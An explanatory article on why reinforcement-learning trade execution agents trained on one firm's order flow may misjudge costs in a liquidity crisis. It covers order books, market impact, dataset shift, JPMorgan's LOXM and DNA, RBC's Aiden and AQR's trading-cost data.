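# Distribution shift in learned trading agents: why a model trained on one institution's order flow may fail in a liquidity crisis

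## How trading agents learn from order flow, and how markets change under them

A learned trading agent is a program that decides how to trade using patterns in past data, whereas older programs follow rules written by a person. Banks, brokers and investment funds use such agents to split large orders, quote prices and forecast price moves. The data often consist of order flow, the sequence of buy and sell orders that reaches a firm or a market. A firm's own order flow is valuable because it is detailed and private, but it covers only certain years and clients. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. In a liquidity crisis, when traders withdraw their resting orders while many holders need to trade in the same direction, that difference may quickly become very large.

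Researchers have measured failures of learned models in simulated markets, and investigators have documented simpler algorithms that made real crises worse. But there appears to be no public record of an agent that learned from one firm's orders and then failed in a liquidity crisis. The expectation that such an agent would fail is therefore partly an inference from how trading works and how these agents learn.

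### The limit order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, as Gould, Porter and colleagues report in *Limit order books* (2010). The book is the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A trader who submits a limit order names the worst price that he or she will accept. If nobody on the other side offers that price, the order rests in the book until somebody does or until its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once against the best resting orders, whatever their price. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give a small example of a book, with prices in dollars:

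| Shares bid for | Bid price | Ask price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 585.33 | 585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | 585.32 | 585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | 585.10 | 586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | 585.05 | 586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | 585.01 | 586.95 | 50 |

The best bid is 585.33 and the best ask is 585.94. The 61-cent gap between them is the spread, and the price halfway between the two is the mid price. Depth is the number of shares quoted at a price or over a range of prices. The five bids here have a total depth of 491 shares.

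Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 100 shares. It takes 18 shares at 585.33, 18 at 585.32 and 64 of the 150 at 585.10, so the seller receives 585.18 on average, about 15 cents less than the best bid before the order. Afterwards the best bid is 585.10, the spread has widened to 84 cents and the mid price has fallen by 11.5 cents. Traders use the term market impact for price moves that their own orders cause and that they pay for.

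Suppose instead that the bids for 150 and 300 shares disappear before the sale. The best bid is still 585.33 and the spread is still 61 cents, but the remaining bids cover only 41 shares, so a market order to sell 100 would use up all the visible bids without being filled. The spread is the cost of trading a very small amount and is a poor guide to the cost of trading more. For this reason Gould and colleagues do not offer a single measure of liquidity, which is roughly how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much. They cite the economist Albert Kyle, who distinguished tightness (the cost of buying and soon selling again), depth (the size of order needed to move the price) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a random shock). A market can stay tight for a while after it has lost depth and resiliency.

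Many of the resting orders belong to market makers, traders who continuously quote a price to buy and a price to sell. A market maker who buys a share at 585.33 and sells it at 585.94 earns the 61 cents between them. The two main risks are being left with a large holding of a falling share and trading with someone who knows better where the price is going, which economists call adverse selection. A market maker who fears either can quote a wider spread or cancel the quotes. According to an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), high-frequency traders, who hold positions very briefly, have no duty to keep quoting in volatile periods and often withdraw, as many did in March 2020. The depth in a record of calm trading therefore depends on quotes that traders were free to cancel.

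### Selling 100,000 shares

An execution agent receives a large order from, say, a pension fund, splits it into small ones, and chooses their timing, price and venue to minimize losses from market impact. The simplest method, time-weighted average price (TWAP), sells equal amounts at equal intervals.

Take an order to sell 100,000 shares in an hour, in a stock that costs 50 dollars, trades 10 million shares a day and has a daily volatility of 2%. A widely used rule of thumb, the square-root law, gives the average price move as

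I = c × σ × √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the order, V the daily volume, σ the daily volatility and c a constant of the order of one. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years and found an average c of 0.842 across stocks. With that value the example order moves the price by about 0.17%, or 8 cents. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), which reconstructs large orders in Apple shares from anonymous Nasdaq data, gives a c of 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. The same order would then cost 7 or 3 cents. Even if the law held perfectly, a rise in daily volatility from 2% to 6% would triple each of these figures.

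The shape of the law seems very stable. Over 2,299 stock samples, Sato and Kanazawa measured an average exponent of 0.489 and attributed the small gap from one half to the limited size of each sample. The scale, c, is less settled. It averaged 0.842 across stocks but 1.501 across individual traders, and they leave open whether it jumps when the structure of a market suddenly changes. They also criticise earlier work for relying on data from specific hedge funds, which were neither complete nor a random sample. A bank or fund that estimates impact from its own past orders has the same problem, and it needs the scale to estimate its trading costs.

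### How the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. JPMorgan and other banks have built learned agents to execute orders. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) describes a clear academic version of the set-up, which applies easily to the example order.

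The hour can be divided into twelve five-minute steps. At each step the agent observes a state. The private part of the state includes the time elapsed, the shares left to sell and the queue positions of the agent's own limit orders. The public part includes the best prices, the depth at several price levels and the recent balance between buying and selling. The agent then takes an action. In Cheridito and Weiss's design, it sends some of the remaining shares as a market order, posts some as limit orders at various prices and holds the rest back. It sells any shares left at the end with a final market order.

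The reward is the cash that came in during the step, minus what the same shares would have brought at the best bid at the very start, divided by the size of the whole order. If the agent sells 10,000 shares at 49.97 and the starting bid was 50.00, the reward for that step is minus 0.3 cents. The twelve rewards add up to the average gain or loss per share against the starting price, a version of the industry's standard measure, implementation shortfall. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, written π, and training searches for the policy that maximises

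J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s₁₁, a₁₁) ]

where s is the state, a the action and r the reward at each step. The symbol E stands for an average over the market conditions in the training environment. A policy can be the best possible one by this formula and still be a poor one under conditions that the environment never produced.

Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trained agents of this type to sell 20 units of bitcoin in ten five-minute steps. They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. After every step, the program compares its estimate with the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. The agents observed only the remaining inventory, the time, the mid price and the spread. They did not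 observe depth, so they could not have distinguished the full book in the table above from the one with the missing bids.

The training data covered six days in January 2023, and the test data covered five later days that month. All the learned agents had a higher average shortfall than TWAP (0.39 basis points, or hundredths of a percent) and than selling everything in the first step (0.21). In 11 of 100 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the basic agent sold nothing in any of 500 test episodes until the simulator forced it to. In a second set of 100 runs, the number fell from 12 to none when Ardaiz and colleagues reduced the share of random actions as training went on. These failures did not require a change in the market, so when a learned agent does badly in a crisis, the crisis may not be the cause.

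### What historical replay leaves out

The low cost of selling everything at once is partly an artefact of the simulation. Ardaiz and colleagues attribute it to a rule that penalises late sales and to the absence of friction. They trained and tested the agent by market replay, in which a program plays back recorded order books and lets the agent trade against them. In their version, the agent's trades do not affect later prices or books.

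More elaborate replay systems do remove the shares that the agent takes. Cheridito and Weiss distinguish this direct impact, which a record of the book is enough to reproduce, from the indirect impact that arises when other traders adjust to what the agent does. Recorded data cannot supply the indirect part. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, write the impact of an order as a difference between two averages:

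impact = E[price | the orders are sent] − E[price | the orders are not sent]

Historical data records how the market behaved either with a given order or without it, but not both. When an agent adds an order during replay, the later orders in the data still come from traders who saw an order book without it. Had they seen the agent selling, some would have cancelled their orders, bid lower, or sold as well.

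Coletta and colleagues had a TWAP agent buy for five minutes, at about 70% of all trading volume, in both a replay of real Nasdaq data and a simulator whose neural network generates new orders in response to the state of the book. During the buying, the price impact was larger in replay, because fewer new orders arrived to refill the levels the agent had emptied. When the agent stopped, the price in replay quickly returned to its historical path, but in the simulator part of the move persisted, as it does in studies of real large orders. Replay can therefore overstate an agent's impact while it trades and understate it afterwards.

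Balch and colleagues found a similar contrast in a market of 100 simple artificial traders. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a single large order and once without it. After the order, the price settled at a new level, whereas in replay it drifted back towards the old one. They worry that a learning agent may come to exploit price histories that a responsive market would never have produced. An agent trained in replay could, for example, learn to sell a large block, wait for the price to recover and sell another.

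Simulators that react to an agent's orders do not clearly solve the problem. Balch and colleagues say it is uncertain which of their two methods is closer to the truth, since nobody can rerun a real market without the order. Coletta and colleagues found that a very crude market-making strategy earned consistently large profits in their generated market, which suggests that a learning agent would also find and exploit such flaws. The assumption behind replay is more reasonable for small orders, as *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) argues of its own replay environment. In the example, an even schedule sells about 8,300 shares every five minutes, or some 6.5% of the volume if trading is spread evenly over a day of six and a half hours. But whether an order is small depends on the depth of the book, and if nine tenths of that depth disappears, the same sale becomes ten times as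 large relative to it.

### Overfitting and distribution shift

There is also only one market history to replay. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data along with the lasting patterns, so that it performs better on that data than on new data. Coletta and colleagues use the term "time-period bias" for a form of overfitting in which a strategy fits one particular history. Overfitting can harm a model even if the market never changes, so it is a separate problem from distribution shift, which can cause a model to fail even if it did not overfit.

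*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), so that P_old(x, y) ≠ P_new(x, y). Here x is the model's inputs, such as the spread, the depth and recent price moves, and y is the outcome it has to predict, such as the cost of selling 10,000 shares in the next five minutes. P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), a shift must change how often each input occurs, how likely each outcome is for a given input, or both.

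*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose that spreads above 10 cents were rare in the training years and are now common, but the cost of selling at any given spread has not changed. The model's estimates at these wider spreads may be poor because the training data contains few examples of them. A common remedy is to retrain with more weight on the old examples that resemble the new conditions, which requires the data to contain some.

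Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). For example, a spread of 10 cents used to go with a selling cost of 4 cents and now goes with 12, because the orders behind the best bid have gone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any model that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The model needs new examples with known outcomes. The selling algorithm in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 had learned nothing from data, but it depended on a similarly fragile relation because it treated volume as a measure of liquidity.

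Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on the model's inputs. If an agent's inputs include depth, the disappearance of the bids for 150 and 300 shares is covariate shift, because the inputs change. For the bitcoin agents of Ardaiz and colleagues, which received only the spread, it would be concept shift, because the same input would mean something different. More detailed inputs can turn some concept shift into covariate shift, but they also leave fewer past examples of any particular combination.

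Selection bias comes from how trades got into the record. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains this with medical scans. If a hospital discards scans because the image is noisy, the relation between image and tumour volume stays the same, and the result is only covariate shift. But if the selection depends on the tumour in a way the image does not show, the model learns a wrong relation.

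A trading desk can produce the same error. Suppose 200 orders look identical to a model, but half are easy and cost 5 basis points, while the other half are hard and cost 25. The true average is 15. Experienced traders recognise three quarters of the hard orders from talking to the client and handle them by telephone. The electronic record then holds 100 easy orders and 25 hard ones, with an average cost of 9. A model trained on this record will underestimate the average cost from the first day the desk sends it every order, even if the market has not changed.

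When there is feedback, using the model changes the data. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of stock price forecasts, which determine trading and hence prices. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, writes the distribution after deployment as D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters. Suppose an agent learns that the book is deepest at half past three and moves its sales to that time. Its own orders use up some of the depth, agents at other firms that found the same pattern use up more, and market makers who notice the regular selling lower their bids. Retraining is the usual response, but each retrained model changes the market again. *Performative Prediction* proposes aiming instead for a model that is best for the distribution it produces.

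Covariate shift and concept shift are kinds of change in the distribution, while selection bias and feedback are causes of such change, so a single event can involve several of them.

### Regimes and crises

Ang and Timmermann observe that markets' behaviour often changes abruptly and that the new behaviour then persists for many periods, as the average, volatility and correlation of stock returns did from the start of the global financial crisis. A regime is a period in which a market's statistical behaviour is roughly stable. *Systemwide Commonalities in Market Liquidity* (2015), a working paper of the US Office of Financial Research, found regimes of high, medium and low liquidity across a broad range of markets and concluded that its method could have given useful warnings up to 15 trading days before the 2008 crisis. However, the researchers built the method knowing that the crisis had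 happened.

A liquidity crisis moves a market into a bad regime and can produce every kind of shift together. For the agent with 100,000 shares to sell, the inputs change first, as spreads and price swings reach values that hardly occur in its training data. The meaning of the inputs changes too, because market makers have stopped refilling the book and the displayed depth supports a smaller sale than it did. The orders also change, as clients who rarely sell now want to sell at once, and a desk that used to keep the hard orders for its human traders may have more of them than those traders can handle. Meanwhile, the agent is selling into a thin book alongside other firms' programs that learned from similar data.

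Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, include interactions of this last kind among five general vulnerabilities of the financial system. They separate exogenous risk, which can be estimated from past prices, from endogenous risk, which comes from market participants reacting to each other and becomes visible only under extreme stress. Learning systems are good at handling exogenous risk, but the paper expects them to struggle with much of the endogenous risk, and to make matters worse if a few vendors supply similar systems to everybody. The argument, written mainly for regulators, is based on economic theory and the history of crises and does not rest on measurements of trading agents.

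Data from a real crisis would not easily show which shift caused the damage, either. Cao, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) note in *DSLOB* that real order book data have no labels marking distribution shifts, so a researcher sees only the combined result.

Most training sets will not contain a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a count by which a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If years were independent, five years of a firm's records would have about an 89% chance of containing none. Liquidity crises in a single market are shorter and more frequent, so this figure exaggerates their rarity, but a large volume of data does not make up for a lack of crises. The Apple study mentioned above used about half a billion order events from 178 trading days, and a crisis in such a record would still be one example,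 however many events it contained. It would also be an imperfect guide to the next crisis. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, crises share general causes such as high debt and a rush for the most liquid assets, but each is unique in its details, and the authorities generally learn which data mattered only after the event.

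## Execution models built on one firm's own trades: JPMorgan and AQR

Banks and fund managers rarely publish the trading records they train their models on. JPMorgan and AQR Capital Management, a large US fund manager, are partial exceptions. Members of JPMorgan's electronic trading team have described learned agents that place orders for the bank's clients, and three AQR researchers used the firm's own trades to estimate trading costs. Neither case includes a public test of a model in a liquidity crisis, but both give a fair idea of which orders end up in one firm's records.

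### LOXM and DNA at JPMorgan

JPMorgan began using LOXM, an agent for executing share orders, in Europe in the first quarter of 2017, according to Finance Magnates' *JPMorgan Targeting a Q4 Rollout for its AI Equities Utility, LOXM*. Executives told the Financial Times that it used deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network) and learned from billions of historical and simulated trades. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) adds that the bank restricted the agent's behaviour while it was learning. Almost everything known about LOXM comes from the bank, which did not respond to an interview request from the magazine of FIA, a futures industry association.

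LOXM has a narrow task. Vaslav Glukhov, who led the bank's research on electronic trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a conference in 2018 that it places limit orders, choosing a quantity, a price and a length of time to leave each one in the book. If an order to buy rests for too long, the price may rise and the agent has to pay more. Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn’t be using single stock algos* (2018) reports that Glukhov's team simulated the orders, their execution and their market impact, and trained the agent on the rewards from these simulations. The team designed LOXM for specific market conditions, order sizes and stocks. Glukhov considered this a strength because he thought general theories of markets leave out what is specific to each market. But there is less reason to expect a specialised agent to do well outside the conditions it was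 designed for.

*Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) describes the bank's approach in more detail. By then the bank was running a second generation of its order-placement engine. An agent that reconsiders its orders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 40 in a game of chess and 200 in a game of Go. The team therefore trained separate policies for short tasks, such as placing a passive order that rests in the book or an aggressive one that trades at once, and then trained longer-term policies to combine them. It also added rules by hand, because an agent cannot learn from market data which actions a regulator or client forbids.

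The team trained its agents in simulated markets, which it said "cannot currently reproduce all" the properties of real ones. It tried especially hard to imitate the market's response to the agent's orders, which replaying historical data leaves out. It also listed realistic training environments among the unsolved problems. The figure of billions of trades is hard to interpret because none of these accounts separates the real trades from the simulated ones, and a simulated trade can only contain behaviour that the simulator's designers or their data put there.

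Bacoyannis and colleagues also wanted their agents to take account of rare, very bad outcomes. They propose to rank actions by the certainty equivalent instead of the average reward:

CE = U⁻¹( E[ U(outcome) ] )

Here U is a utility function that gives extra weight to bad outcomes if the client dislikes risk, and CE is the certain outcome that the client would like as much as the uncertain one. Suppose one way of selling always costs 5 basis points, while another costs 2 in 95% of cases and 40 in the other 5%. The second is cheaper on average, at 3.9. But with the utility function U(x) = −exp(x/10), where x is the cost in basis points, it is as bad as a certain cost of 13.6, so a cautious agent chooses the first. Risk aversion only protects an agent from dangers that occur in its training, though. If the simulator never produces the 40-point outcome, the second method appears to cost 2 every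 time, and the cautious agent chooses it too.

In 2019 JPMorgan launched a related system for currencies, the deep neural network for algo execution, or DNA. Chi Nzelu, a senior manager of the bank's electronic trading business, said that DNA used simulated data from different market conditions to choose the order placement and trading style with the least market impact, then used reinforcement learning to assess individual choices (Markets Media, *JPMorgan Readies Next-Gen FX Algos*, 2019). The bank later phased DNA out, citing problems with data interpretation and the system's complexity, and turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients (FX Markets, *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*).

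The bank did not mention a crisis or a trading loss, so DNA is not an example of a learned agent that failed because of distribution shift. The bank's stated reasons are consistent with Glukhov's 2018 warning about LOXM that the bank could not justify a trade to clients or regulators by saying the machine had chosen it. Still, an agent whose decisions are hard to explain in normal conditions would probably also be hard to diagnose when conditions changed.

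### March 2020 and RBC's Aiden

The start of the coronavirus pandemic in March 2020 was a natural test for execution agents. Chatterjee (2020) reported for Reuters, in *Algorithm usage rises in choppy currency markets*, that spreads on even some of the most actively traded currencies widened to levels last seen in the 2008 crisis. Most of the published figures, however, measure how much clients used algorithms. At JPMorgan, clients placed more than 60% of currency trades above 10 million dollars through algorithms that month, up from less than 50% a year earlier. Clients had several reasons to use algorithms besides good performance. For example, some were working from home on fewer screens and wanted to save their attention for harder trades.

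The evidence on performance is thin and comes mainly from firms that sell or assess algorithms. In Euromoney's *Adapt and thrive*, Ralf Donner of Goldman Sachs said that results against the usual benchmarks remained roughly normally distributed but with a larger standard deviation. Clients therefore received very bad and very good prices more often. BestX, which analyses trading costs, found that the most aggressive algorithms did better in the first quarter of 2020 than in the previous quarter. According to Markets Media, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found that passive algorithms outperformed aggressive ones at the height of the crisis. The two findings are compatible because BestX compared one style of trading across two periods, while the BIS compared two styles in the same period.

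Few of these algorithms seem to have been learned agents. BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning*, published in October 2020, found that firms mostly used machine learning offline, to set an algorithm's parameters before it traded, and that such algorithms had not yet proved substantially better than traditional ones. TWAP was still the most widely used type. The report says more dynamic algorithms did quite well in March 2020, but describes the evidence as anecdotal. It also says many providers, particularly large dealers, rely substantially on their own past trades to estimate market impact and the share of an order that a venue will fill, so even a simple algorithm can depend on one firm's records.

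Aiden, from RBC Capital Markets in Canada, is the clearest public case of a bank claiming that a learned agent succeeded in the pandemic. It uses deep reinforcement learning, and its first version tries to match or beat the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the market over the period of the order. Shary Mudassir, an RBC executive, said that Aiden recognised and adapted to the sudden changes in the market, "allowing it to preserve performance". The TRADE's *Traders at RBC Capital Markets develop AI-based electronic trading platform* quotes this claim without any figures. RBC launched Aiden in the autumn of 2020, according to WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (2021), so it was not generally available to clients in March. It may have traded on a small scale before the launch, but Mudassir did not say when or how much.

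Such an agent might adapt in two ways. It could follow a fixed policy that reacts to live data, for example by selling more slowly when the spread is wide. This works if wide spreads in the new market mean roughly what they meant in the training data. Or it could change the policy itself as it learns from new trades, which takes time and requires enough trades with known outcomes. *About Aiden*, by the bank's research centre, RBC Borealis, says that Aiden learns from its experiences and adjusts to changing conditions in real time, which could describe either approach.

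The choice of benchmark also matters, because an agent could perform as well as usual against the VWAP in a crisis while its clients did very badly. Suppose a share falls steadily from 50 dollars to 48 during an hour of even trading, so that the VWAP is 49. An agent that sells throughout the hour at an average of 48.99 falls short of the VWAP by only 1 cent, or about 2 basis points. Against the starting price, the client has lost 1.01 dollars a share, or 202 basis points. Part of this loss would have occurred whatever the agent did, and comparing with the VWAP is a reasonable way to remove that part. But the comparison also hides any mistake in deciding to spread the sale over the hour, and it removes some of the agent's own impact, since the agent's trades count towards the average.

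RBC later added Aiden Arrival, whose benchmark is the price when the order arrives, and *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* describes plans to use the technology for currencies and interest rates. These are signs of commercial success, but judging how Aiden performed in the crisis would require its trading costs for each order and those of a simple algorithm given similar orders at the same time.

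### AQR's estimate of trading costs

AQR's work is easier to assess because it includes numbers. In *Trading Costs* (2018), Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, who all worked at AQR, analysed $1.7 trillion of the firm's trades in 21 developed stock markets over 19 years. The records ran from August 1998 to June 2016 and covered almost 10,000 stocks, according to Advisor Perspectives' *How Trading Costs Erode Factor Returns* (2019). They included each trade's direction and size, the price at the start and the price at which the trade took place. Researchers who use public data usually can't tell which small trades belong to the same large order, so they can't measure the cost of that order directly.

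Frazzini and colleagues found trading costs about a tenth as large as earlier studies had suggested. Alpha Architect's *The Best Research Paper Ever Written on Trading Costs* quotes their estimate of the average market impact, which is just under 9 basis points, or about 4.5 cents on a $50 share. An early draft, *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (2012), concluded that investors could run certain well-known strategies at more than ten times the scale that previous research implied. AQR had a commercial interest in this result because it sells such strategies, but the result may still be correct.

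They then fitted a model to the AQR data and tested it on trading costs from three brokers (ITG, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan), the consulting firm Ancerno and two index funds. One fund follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and the other the Russell 2000 index of smaller ones. The model did better than others in the literature, and Swedroe, in *Trading Cost Truths*, says it predicted the two funds' costs accurately.

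AQR may simply have had better data, and the earlier estimates may have been wrong. The index funds are good evidence for this, because an index fund has to trade when its index changes and so has less freedom than AQR to wait for a good price. *Stock Market Liquidity and the Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* gives some further support. It uses trades by many US institutions and also finds lower costs than previous studies, at 17 basis points a year for a strategy based on company size, 24 for one that buys cheap shares and 274 for one that buys recent winners. Even with good data, the cost of a strategy evidently depends heavily on how often it trades.

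The low figure could also reflect the cost of trading for one patient investor. AQR follows patterns in share prices that often take months to pay off, so it can usually split an order and wait. If a trade looks too expensive, a manager can reduce or cancel it, and the part that never took place does not appear in a record of executed trades. A fund whose clients are withdrawing their money has much less choice. The AQR record includes the 2008 crisis, and Frazzini and colleagues examine how costs vary over time, but AQR chose to make even the trades from that year.

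AQR's US sample is also skewed toward large companies, whose shares are usually cheaper to trade. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu (2025), in *Price Impact in Closing Auctions, Opening Auctions, and Continuous Markets*, report that it covers 20.9% of the stocks but 71.8% of their total market value. The average company in the sample is therefore worth almost ten times as much as the average company outside it. They conclude that cost estimates from institutional trades do not apply to US stocks as a whole. They also note that market impact has declined over the years, possibly because exchanges compete more and quote prices in finer steps. Some of the gap between AQR and earlier studies may therefore reflect the age of the earlier data.

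Both readings are probably partly true. The tests on outside data make it unlikely that the low costs are peculiar to AQR. But those tests covered large institutions and index funds, and a model that predicts their costs well may still be inaccurate for a small stock or a forced sale. If a bank trained an execution agent on such a model, the agent would learn the trading costs of investors who can mostly choose when to trade.

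### Differences between clients

A broker's records may be more representative than a single manager's because they include many clients, but those clients differ in how well they predict prices, which raises a different problem. In *Short-Term Trading Skill*, Sağlam, Moallemi and Sotiropoulos (2016) studied orders that a large broker executed by algorithm. The data hid the clients' names but showed which orders came from the same client. About a third of the clients were systematically skilled or unskilled at short-term timing compared with the rest. Skilled clients tended to buy just before the price rose for reasons other than their own trading, while unskilled clients tended to buy just before it fell.

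This distorts the measured cost of trading. Suppose two clients buy the same amount of the same share, and each pushes the price up by 10 basis points. For unrelated reasons, the price also rises by 12.5 after the skilled client buys and falls by 12.5 after the unskilled one does. Their orders appear to cost 22.5 and −2.5 basis points. The 25-point gap matches the difference in expected costs that Sağlam and colleagues found on new data. If the broker handles equal numbers of each kind of order, the average is 10 and the errors cancel. If four fifths of the orders come from skilled clients, the average is 17.5, although each order still moves the market by 10.

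In the study, a model that used only order characteristics explained 0.5% of the variation in returns during execution. Adding the clients' skill raised this to 10%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but a client's identity predicted returns far better than the size and speed of the order did. Skilled clients cost a market maker money, but they harm a broker who only executes their orders mainly by distorting its estimates. Skilled clients also placed relatively larger orders, so a model that ignores identity may attribute to size an effect that comes from timing.

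In a crisis the mix of clients is likely to change. A client who seldom sold before may need cash, and one with good timing in calm markets may be forced to sell at a bad moment. If the model does not use client identity as an input, the same order now has a different cost than before. A model that does use identity can adjust for the new mix, but its measures of client skill come from voluntary trades. A pension fund with poor timing could look highly skilled for a week because others were forced to sell after it did.

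Different types of firm also respond to different conditions in the order book. Lehalle and Neuman (2018), in *Incorporating Signals into Optimal Trading*, examined nine months of data for 13 stocks on the Nordic exchanges of NASDAQ OMX, which disclosed the buyer and seller in each trade until 2014. They divided most of the exchange's members into global investment banks, institutional brokers, high-frequency market makers and high-frequency proprietary traders. They then measured the balance between bids and offers, which predicts the next price move, just before each group traded. High-frequency traders in particular used this signal. A bank's record of its own trades therefore mostly covers the order-book conditions in which that bank tends to trade. It has fewer examples of the conditions in which other firms trade, and an agent trained on it may face higher costs when trading in those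 conditions.

### The bias from orders a firm cannot see

Even a perfect record of one firm's orders leaves out everyone else's trades. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, studied large orders by many US institutions and found that prices respond mainly to the combined net flow, not to individual orders. This makes sense in an anonymous market. If two funds sell the same share on the same day, a market maker cannot easily tell which one is causing the selling pressure, and both receive a lower price.

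A simple equation describes the effect on a model. Let q be the firm's net order flow in a share on a given day and m the net flow of everyone else, both as percentages of normal daily volume. Buying counts as positive and selling as negative. Let y be the price move in basis points, which is a cost to the firm when it goes in the same direction as its order:

y = a·q + b·m + noise

The coefficients a and b are the effects of the firm's own flow and of other people's. Since the firm does not observe m, it estimates the effect of q alone by linear regression. The slope it obtains is Cov(q,y)/Var(q), where Cov is the covariance of two variables and Var the variance of one. Substituting the equation for y gives

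slope = [ a·Var(q) + b·Cov(q,m) + Cov(q,noise) ] / Var(q)

If the noise is unrelated to q, the last term is zero, and

slope = a + b·Cov(q,m)/Var(q)

The ratio Cov(q,m)/Var(q) is the amount that others tend to trade in the same direction for every 1% that the firm trades. If it is zero, the regression gives a. If others usually trade alongside the firm, the slope overstates the firm's own impact because it includes part of theirs. A client with good timing also violates the assumption about noise, because it buys more before prices rise for reasons unrelated to its trades.

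In an invented example, a is 4 basis points and b is 2 basis points for each 1% of daily volume. a is larger because the firm bears the full effect of its own order, while part of the others' flow arrives after it has finished. The firm sells 5% of daily volume. In calm markets the ratio is 0.5, so others sell another 2.5% on average. When all sell together the ratio is 4, so others sell 20%. In the last row of the table, the market is also thinner, so every order moves the price twice as far. Amounts in the table are in basis points.

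| Market | a | b | Ratio | Cost per 1% sold | Cost of selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| All sell together | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 60 |
| All sell together in a thinner market | 8 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 120 |

A model fitted to the calm period predicts 25 in all three rows, but the true cost in the last row is almost five times as high.

For a model whose only input is q, both changes are concept shift. If m were also an input, the rise from 25 to 60 would only be covariate shift, and a model with the right equation would still predict 60. The rise from 60 to 120 would still be concept shift because the coefficients have changed, so even a model with complete data on everyone's orders would be wrong. Better data on other traders would help with the first change, but handling the second requires either data from a thin market or an input, such as depth, that measures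 how thin the market has become.

There is no unique way to divide the 95-point error between unseen flow and the thinner market, because their effects multiply. If the unseen flow is counted first, it adds 35 points and the thinner market adds 60. But if the coefficients double first, the cost rises from 25 to 50, and the unseen flow then adds 70. An investigator who has only the final cost of a bad trade could not separate the two causes at all.

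The straight-line equation simplifies the arithmetic but probably exaggerates the effect of crowded selling. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review of research on market impact, applies the square-root law to the total flow of all large orders. With a daily volatility of 2% and a constant of one, total sales of 7.5% of daily volume move the price by 55 basis points, and sales of 25% move it by 100. The larger sales move the price 1.8 times as far, compared with 2.4 times in the table. If volatility also doubles, these factors become 3.7 and 4.8. The form of the equation can make a larger difference. For an order of 1% of daily volume in a closing auction, Goyal and colleagues estimate an impact of 17.7 basis points with a square-root model, whereas an earlier linear model gave 2.35.

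Under the square-root law, a very small order can also be expensive. If others sell 20% of daily volume, the price falls by 89 basis points even if the firm sells nothing, and the firm's own 5% adds only 11. Bucci and colleagues found in their data that the average price move likewise approached a positive value as an institution's own order shrank towards zero, which the flow of other institutions can explain. The usual advice to trade less or more slowly would therefore do little for a firm trading in the same direction as many others.

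The same problem can make a model misleading even after retraining. Suppose the firm collects enough data while it and the others are selling together, and the model learns the new slope of 12. Its forecast of 60 for the usual order is then correct. If the agent sells only 2.5% today, the model predicts a cost per share of 30. But the others still sell their 20%, so the true cost is 4 × 2.5 + 2 × 20, or 50. The agent also has half its shares left to sell tomorrow, possibly at a lower price. An execution agent has to predict what would happen if the firm changed its behaviour, and a regression can get this wrong even when it correctly predicts what usually happens when the firm trades.

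The ratio can also be negative, which may be one reason for low costs such as AQR's. A patient fund may often buy when others want to sell. If others sell 1.5% for every 1% that it buys, the slope in the example is 4 − 2 × 1.5, or 1, and an order of 5% costs 5 basis points. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) use a theoretical model to predict that an institution's costs depend strongly on whether other investors are trading in the opposite direction. If a patient fund then has to sell along with everyone else, as some quantitative funds did in August 2007, the ratio changes from −1.5 to 4 and the cost rises from 5 to 60 basis points, even if a and b don't change. In that case, data from the firm with the lowest costs in calm markets would be the most misleading guide to costs in a crisis.

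### Estimating the missing flow

Researchers with data on a whole market, such as Sato and Kanazawa, can in principle observe both q and m. A bank or fund usually has to estimate m. It can partly address this problem by comparing the stocks it traded with similar stocks it did not. Swedroe reports that impact was 4 basis points higher for the stocks AQR traded than for similar stocks that its algorithm did not trade that day. This comparison removes the effect of selling across all similar stocks, but not the effect of other investors' selling concentrated in the stocks the firm traded.

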